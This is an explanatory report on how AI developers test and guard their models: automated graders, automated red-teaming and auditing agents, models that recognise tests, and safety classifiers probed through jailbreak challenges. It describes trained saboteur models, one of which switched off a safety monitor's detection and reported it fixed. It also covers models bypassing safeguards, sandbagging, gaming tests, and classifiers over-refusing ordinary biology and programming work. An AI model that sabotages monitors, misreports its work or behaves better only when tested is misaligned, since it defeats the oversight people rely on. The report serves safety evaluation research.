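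A monitor classified GPT-5.5's actions in these sessions by type and severity. GPT-4o rated whether GPT-5.5's answers reflected harmful stereotypes about men and women, and OpenAI says GPT-4o's ratings had proved consistent with human ratings. Models also have larger roles in automated behavioural audits such as Petri. Claude supplied ratings for Anthropic's estimate of how much of the company's research Claude leads.

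### What people still check

The most important check is to compare a grader's judgments with those of experts on the same answers. OpenAI published HealthBench's 60,896 physician grades, so anyone can test a new grader against them. OpenAI's sample for the GPT-5.5 monitor was much smaller, with 21 internal transcripts that staff labelled as clearly serious and 63 as borderline. Averaged over ten attempts on each transcript, the monitor rated 97.6% of the clearly serious cases and 69% of the borderline ones as serious.

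Such samples go out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both people and the automated grader agreed most on the work of weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from an expert's. A grader that passed its test on last year's answers may do worse on this year's, so developers need fresh human labels when a model improves. The answers can change within days during reinforcement learning.

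People also investigate suspicious results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also stopped using two tests of whether a model's reasoning can be monitored, because one had a mismatch between two of its graders and the other graded answers unreliably. But an investigation usually starts because a score looks wrong, so a grader error that produces a plausible score may go unnoticed.

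Writing the standard is the third job that people have largely kept in evaluations, although models are taking it over in some training experiments. For GDPval, OpenAI's models screened each proposed task for errors, but experts could ignore the suggestions and had final responsibility for it. Anthropic notes that when it let agents run an open-ended safety research project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

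Outsiders have audited graders that developers made public. Agnoli and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's agreement figure for HealthBench, and Pombal and colleagues found a bias on the same test that would not show up in an agreement figure alone. Both audits relied on published rubrics, and the first also needed OpenAI's grading prompt and the physicians' individual grades. Outsiders would need the same materials from the company to audit a grader that supplies rewards for a frontier model. They would also need answers from different stages of training to check whether the grader's errors had grown.

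## Comparative tests: automated red-teaming beside human testers

A grader can only judge the answers it receives, so someone also has to put the model into situations where it might behave badly. At first, people did this by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic collected 38,961 human attempts to provoke its early models. Automated red-teaming uses other models to search for these situations. To justify this, developers compare what automated and human testers find, or plant a problem in a model and see whether the automated tester finds it.

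### How the search works

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described the basic method, which they developed at DeepMind:

1. One model writes test cases, such as questions to a chatbot.
2. The target model responds to each one.
3. A classifier scores the responses for harm.
4. The software uses the scores to steer the next round, for instance by training the first model on the cases that worked.

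The tester model now chooses what to test, the classifier determines what counts as a failure, and a rule sets when to stop. Perez and colleagues stopped their first search at 500,000 different questions. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 failures. The tester model wrote all the questions from a short prompt in which people asked for a list of questions. Adapting such a prompt to a new kind of behaviour usually took a few minutes.

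People can weed out the classifier's false alarms afterwards, but if the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the search will miss every example of it.

### Rewarding novelty as well as success

Perez and colleagues also trained the tester with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The share of its questions that drew such replies rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked.

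If one question works 90% of the time and a hundred others work 50% of the time, a tester gets the most reward by asking only the first, so developers learn about one fault and miss the others.

OpenAI's answer was to reward novelty too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a model turn thousands of examples, many of them from earlier human red-teaming, into separate goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the grader. They then trained a tester to make several attempts at each goal, with a novelty reward for every attempt after the first:

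$$R_{\text{novelty}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\ \text{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

$p_T$ is the new attempt, $p_t$ is an earlier one, and sim measures their similarity, with 1 for identical texts. The software multiplies this reward by the reward for success. Repeating an attack that works 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 0 = 0. A new attack that works half the time and has a similarity of 0.3 to the closest earlier one earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise length, because the tester could make an old attack look new by padding it with arbitrary text.

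They tried several methods on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, variety is 0 if all the attacks are identical.

| How the tester learned | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt with an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

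OpenAI's method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. However, the success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When success instead required the target to do the specific thing the automated tester was assigned to elicit, the rate was only 3%. The tester had learned to elicit some kind of unsafe reply, mostly regardless of its assignment, so people had less control over what it tested than the list of goals suggests.

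Measures of variety can mislead as well. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their variety score. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another method, reports that rewards based on past attempts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. An automated tester can also earn its reward by fooling the grader instead of the target, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem.

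### Continuous testing and auditing agents

By 2025, developers were routinely using automated testers on products. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that an automated red team continually attacked Gemini with indirect prompt injections, instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Some defences that had stopped a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacks adapted to them, which is a good reason to keep testing continually.

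In December 2025 OpenAI described a tester it had trained with reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The tester found kinds of attack that had not come up in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks and released an update.

These testers look for a known kind of failure, while an auditing agent looks for any worrying tendencies in a model. Anthropic open-sourced one such agent, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a seed, a short instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, going back to try a different approach if one leads nowhere. A judge model scores the transcript. *Petri* (2025) reports that in the tool's first trial, on 14 frontier models with 111 seeds, it elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation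 with misuse.

Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

Petri's scores depend heavily on which scenarios people choose. The scores can show which of two models behaves worse in the same scenarios, but not how often either misbehaves in ordinary use.

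Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic researchers released two months later, measures one behaviour in depth. An agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might elicit it, plays them out with the target, and passes the transcripts to a judge. Each conversation ends when the agent has elicited the behaviour or reached a limit on turns. A researcher might use Petri to discover that a model flatters users and Bloom to measure how widespread the flattery is.

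The choice of tester model affects the result. When GPT-5 ran Bloom's scenarios on a model with an artificially peppy personality, it hardly elicited the trait. The model's score differed from a normal model's by about 1 point on a 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points for other testers. A low score can therefore mean that the target is well behaved or that the tester is bad at eliciting the behavior.

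### Comparisons with human testers

Perez and colleagues compared their automated testers' questions with 2,598 written by paid human adversaries. One version of the trained tester matched the people on both difficulty and variety, but people and automated testers tended to find different failures. People often provoked the chatbot with offensive questions, which made up 36% of theirs, compared with at most 19% for the automated methods and 2.3% for the version without training. The automated testers thus found more innocent-looking questions that led to offensive replies, a failure that ordinary users could run into by accident. Perez and colleagues concluded that manual and automated testing complement each other.

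A larger comparison comes from an online competition with 30 challenges in breaking language-model systems. Rob Mulla and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. About 5% of participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled to begin with, so the software may not account for the whole difference. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were faster than successful automated ones.

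The severity of attacks is harder to compare than their number. The 2022 classifier estimated how likely a reply was to be offensive, not how much harm it would do. Beutel and colleagues considered short, simple attacks more valuable to find because real people are more likely to think of them. By that standard, an elaborate attack that only a trained model would find may matter less, at least until attackers train such models too.

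Automation saves researchers' time. Anthropic says testing one hypothesis with Petri takes minutes of hands-on work, and Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate evaluations of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models. But these figures leave out computing costs, and reading transcripts can take up the time saved in writing tests.

### Recovering problems planted on purpose

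To find out what a tester misses, which a count of failures can't show, researchers train or instruct a model to behave badly in a particular way and check whether the tester notices. They estimate a classifier's recall in a similar way, by planting bad items.

| Test | Automated tester's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator agent, 2025 | Find one hidden goal | 13% of single runs, 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
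| Anthropic's red-teaming agent, 2025 | Find unspecified bad behaviour | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Bloom, 2025 | Measure a behaviour that researchers named | Told altered and normal models apart for 9 of 10 behaviours |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Name the hidden behaviour in up to ten guesses | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Anthropic's sabotage audit, 2026 | Identify saboteurs among five models | 1 of 3 from automated summaries, 3 of 3 with a person |

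The first test comes closest to a direct comparison with people, because Anthropic had already given the same puzzle to four teams of researchers, three of which found the hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent tended to fixate on its first idea, which is why pooling many runs helped. Anthropic used this puzzle while developing the agent, so 42% may overstate how well the agent would do on a new one.

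The red-teaming agent's score of 7 out of 10 also depended on people reviewing a large number of possibly worrying transcripts. A reader's comment under the post pointed out that the agents found self-promotion but missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberate underperformance on research and writing code to pass specific tests. Bloom's one failure was on self-promotion, and it was not really a fault in the tool, because the normal model turned out to promote itself about as much as the altered one.

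The most thorough test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

Giving this agent summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. With the summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. It recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard seeds mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries may have drawn the agent's attention away from other things.

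The best tool had a second model write many varied prompts at once. It raised success above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Models that develop bad behaviour in real training may be more like the second group, since they usually learn it by practising it rather than reading about it. If so, the overall figure of 58% is optimistic.

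Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem fixed. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results and identified all five correctly.

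The automated summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had caught the other two in individual transcripts, which the judge had almost always flagged correctly, but the summary and averages obscured this evidence. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.04. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

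The two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the task harder. Against the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their averages alone. But the task was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from auditors or to recognise tests.

### Models that recognise tests

The main objection to automated red-teaming is that capable models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. An automated search can then test thousands of scenarios and find little, while the model behaves differently in real use. Human red-teaming has the same problem, but a simulated world contains more clues that it is a test, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or an unrealistic user.

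Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two ways to make target models less likely to suspect a test. Researchers added concrete detail to the seeds, and a classifier checked each of the auditor's messages for realism and sent implausible ones back for rewriting before the target saw them. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. A model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of transcripts would still do so in about 10.5% after a 47.3% reduction.

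These figures count only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic expects that unwritten suspicion also fell but has no concrete evidence of how much. Greater realism also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour could mean that the test no longer measured whether models would misbehave.

Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the software it would use in deployment, such as a coding agent, with its real instructions and tools. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops Petri, built Dish with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) combined Dish with repeatedly critiquing and rewriting the auditor's messages, which tripled how often audits won comparisons for realism. *Improving Petri scheming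 audits with environment blueprints* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that Petri makes up a new environment for each run, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare.

OpenAI instead tests its models by replaying real work, as it did with GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and never tried to bypass an automated safeguard that Sol had tried to bypass in 5% of cases.

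How much this proves is disputed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra recognised tests more often and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction, according to Transformer, a publication on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to drawing general conclusions about alignment from flags on simulated everyday tasks. OpenAI made a similar concession six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on test recognition.

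Tests can also miss a misaligned model. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Failures that automated red-teaming finds are therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result, especially for a model that often recognises tests.

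### What people still decide

People choose which threats to test for, and the choice matters, because Petri did poorly in AuditBench on behaviours its seeds weren't designed to find. Anthropic added 70 seeds for *Petri 2.0*. Its researchers spent most of their seed-writing time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They tried drafts on a few models, sometimes older ones that misbehave more readily, and read the transcripts to see whether the auditor had done what they intended.

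People also confirm findings. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1. That supports using the judge to rank transcripts, but 40 is a small sample, and the researchers had refined their instructions around the failures of Claude models. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used judge models from three companies, which makes a bias towards one developer's models less likely to decide a comparison. Anthropic also transferred Petri to an independent organisation, partly so that others would see the results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

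Deciding what to do about a failure is harder to automate than finding it. Perez and colleagues' results suggested removing examples from the training data, changing the chatbot's instructions or blocking certain phrases, but each option could also make harmless answers worse. Anthropic has begun to test whether agents can propose and try out changes to training for ten known alignment failures. It calls the early results positive, but cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. If agents choose fixes by their effect on evaluation scores, they may select some changes that improve a model's behaviour mainly in tests.

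## Challenge tests and live traffic: classifiers that allow, block or reroute requests

Developers can't train every failure out of a model before release, so safety classifiers also check requests and answers during use. To justify this handoff, developers cite challenge tests, in which people try to extract dangerous information from a guarded model, often for prize money, and counts of how much ordinary traffic the classifier stops.

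### From request to answer

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. While Claude reads the request, a probe examines its activations, the numbers the model calculates internally on the way to an answer. The probe is a simple formula that turns them into a score for harm.
2. Claude starts to answer, and the probe updates its score with every token.
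3. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together.
4. The software combines the two scores and either lets the answer continue or stops it.

The combined score is a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher score means harm is more likely. If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the second classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the user would get the answer and never know about the escalation.

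The probe needs very little extra compute because it uses activations Claude has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one of Google's open models needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

Other developers use similar designs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 program for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most candidates. Any such cascade can miss harmful exchanges, because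 the better classifier never checks those that the first stage lets through.

A check can lead to several results:

| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The user receives the model's answer |
| Refuse | The system blocks the request or stops the answer partway |
| Reroute | A different model answers |
| Restrict the account | The developer applies stricter checks to the user's later requests, or bans the user |

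Developers use these checks as well as training the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so the model may refuse a request even when no classifier has acted.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

A classifier learns from examples, but companies have few real conversations about building weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic instead generates examples from written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules list both restricted subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

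A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests on all these subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software translates and rephrases the examples and adds known attack styles. Anthropic mixes in ordinary requests from contractors and trains the classifier on the whole set. Without examples on the permitted subjects, the classifier would block too much.

The labels apply to whole answers, but the classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Towards the end of training, Sharma and colleagues therefore use the highest probability of harm so far:

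$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's score after token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The estimate can rise during an answer but never fall. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good. For the newer probe, Anthropic averages scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't get a harmless answer flagged.

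People then decide how many false alarms to accept. For the 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues capped the added refusals at 0.5% on longer chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection, and set looser limits on two other sets of requests. Software tried combinations of thresholds and picked the one that blocked the most attacks within those limits.

### A million requests, a hundred of them harmful

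A safety classifier's precision is lower when harmful requests are rare, just as the page filter's was when bad pages were rare. Suppose users send one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 95 of the harmful requests, but also about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in eleven blocked requests is therefore harmful.

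A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more harmful requests. Adding a second stage allows the first to flag far too much without bothering users. In this example, the first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Of the requests that reach it, the second stage catches 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

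| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict stage | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Loose first stage alone | 99 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Loose first stage, then the second | 95 | About 50 | 66% |

The system catches as many harmful requests as before with a twentieth of the false alarms. Real systems gain less if the second stage tends to wrongly flag the same harmless requests as the first.

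At five minutes per case, a person would need 91 hours to review everything the single strict stage blocked, compared with 12 hours for the two-stage system's output. People can therefore review the smaller set, although usually too late to change the answer. Their review matters more for decisions about accounts, where a user who has triggered the classifier twenty times is easier to judge than one who has triggered it once.

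The defence also benefits when an attacker needs many answers. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more dangerous models, assumes that anyone using a model to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a classifier missed 5% of harmful requests at random, almost nobody could get twenty in a row past it. Challenge tests mainly look for universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field, because an attacker who has one doesn't have to rely on random misses.

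### The challenges of 2025

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers in three ways, each on a different setup.

| | Private bounty programme | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | Not applicable | 3,700 hours |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
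| Result | Nobody answered all ten questions with one jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | Four participants answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the bounty programme, an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants submitted 113 reports and Anthropic paid $95,000. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the fault was in the software around the classifier, which shows that developers need to test the whole system.

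The prototype that resisted these attackers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have released it. Anthropic's better-known figures come from a later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. That rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant, and it was for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. With the broader rules used in the bounty programme, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

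The public challenge in February 2025 was a tougher test of a more usable system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Claude graded the answers, and Anthropic later found that 0.26% of the grades would have changed with a better procedure.

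The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and retrain the classifiers. In other ways the challenge was harder for attackers, because it ended after seven days and a government weapons programme could spend far more than the prizes on offer. The result is good evidence that most skilled people would need many hours to break the system, but weak evidence about what a patient, well-funded group could do.

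An attacker who gets detailed answers to only some questions may still be unable to complete a process with many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer on each step, the best result any bounty participant achieved. The chance of detailed answers on all of ten steps would then be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. They present this calculation as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can look up some of them elsewhere.

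### What improved in the 2026 version

Further testing showed that the first system had weaknesses because one classifier checked only the request and another only the answer. Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that checks both, then added the first stage, which uses less compute, and the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

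| Version | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

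The same article reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but this compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, which used different rules and a different sample. The drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the old design. The final version also refused slightly more often than the two before it. All of these rates are tiny, though. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500.

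The gain in security is plausible but less certain than it appears in the table. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Because they found only one vulnerability, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the first version's 0.019. The tests also used different questions, prizes and guarded models. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model stages, after substantial effort with automated tools.

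Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic in the background. This shows how many ordinary users the system would have interrupted, but the count would not include successful attacks, because the classifiers would have scored them as harmless. In a challenge test, participants ask forbidden questions on purpose, so the results contain almost no information about how often the classifiers would interrupt students and doctors with legitimate questions.

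### OpenAI's monitors, rerouting and age prediction

OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages. A fast classifier first determines whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. *Exstill* reports that on GPT-5's thinking models this check covers all traffic, including users' messages, the model's calls to tools and its final output. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. Recognising a topic is easier, but it sends many harmless exchanges, such as homework questions, to the second stage.

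OpenAI gave an early measure of recall in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. Its monitor caught 305 of the 309 unsafe answers that human testers had obtained, or 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers could not change their approach after a block, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with people who do.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its first product to carry the safeguards for "High" biological capability. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the safeguards a precaution. It repeats OpenAI's view that misuse would take weeks or months of questions, which gives a monitor time to detect it. The UK AI Security Institute tested the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

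OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity in 2026. When its systems flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as having a high risk of misuse, they rerouted it to the less capable GPT-5.2. Security professionals could apply for verified access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations.

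OpenAI has also strengthened the model's own refusals. In its tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers work.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that when ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which OpenAI considered better at handling it, whatever model the user had chosen. Some paying users objected to losing the model they had picked. A mistaken reroute is less of a problem for the user than a refusal, but the user still can't overrule it at the time.

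Age prediction classifies accounts instead of requests. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the restrictions for minors, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Adults who are wrongly restricted can prove their age with a selfie through an outside company. Appeals reveal only these errors, because teenagers mistaken for adults have no reason to complain.

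OpenAI launched its system for identifying minors without publishing error rates. The company reports that Astra applies the boundaries for under-18s more consistently than its predecessor. That comparison covers only the model's behaviour after the system has treated someone as a minor, so it doesn't show how often the system identifies minors correctly.

### Releasing Fable 5 behind classifiers

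In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic released it on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into rival models. When a classifier detected a covered request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system notified the user. The case for release depended on this rerouting, because if the classifiers worked, the public would get no more help with a cyberattack from Fable 5 than from a model already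 on sale.

Anthropic supported the case with several tests. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade the safeguards. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one despite having only a short time with the system. Anthropic concluded that it could make remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely. This is a weaker standard than preventing jailbreaks.

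This caution burdened ordinary users. The classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the Sonnet 4.5 test, since one session can contain many queries and the new classifiers covered far more subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the burden that frequent refusals place on clinicians, students and teachers. Rerouting reduces that burden because these users still get an answer.

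Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since every other model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

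The dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak's severity, for which the industry had no common standard. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, even if it embarrasses the developer. Scoring requires comparisons with other models, which a government that has to react within days may not have.

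In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier rerouted biology requests about 85% less often. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. The earlier false alarms therefore came partly from the rules and threshold people had chosen, which they could correct without changing the main model.

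Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes further outside tests of the cybersecurity safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
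- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both of them dual-use.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that its policy allowed the individual requests involved. This may well be right, but Anthropic was deciding what counted as a failure of its own safeguards. Fable 5.1 interrupted defensive programming less often than Fable 5, but still more often than Opus 5.

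Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable 5.2, its newest model, to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. OpenAI makes a similar argument for GPT-5.6. It treats all three versions as High capability in both fields and concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks.

### Who sets the limits and reviews mistakes

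Company staff write the rules and choose how cautious the classifiers should be. For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
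| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than it gave earlier models. It has since moved the boundaries. Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search more often helps attackers.

Professionals whose requests the classifiers often block can apply to a verification programme and then work under looser safeguards. Anthropic runs separate programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

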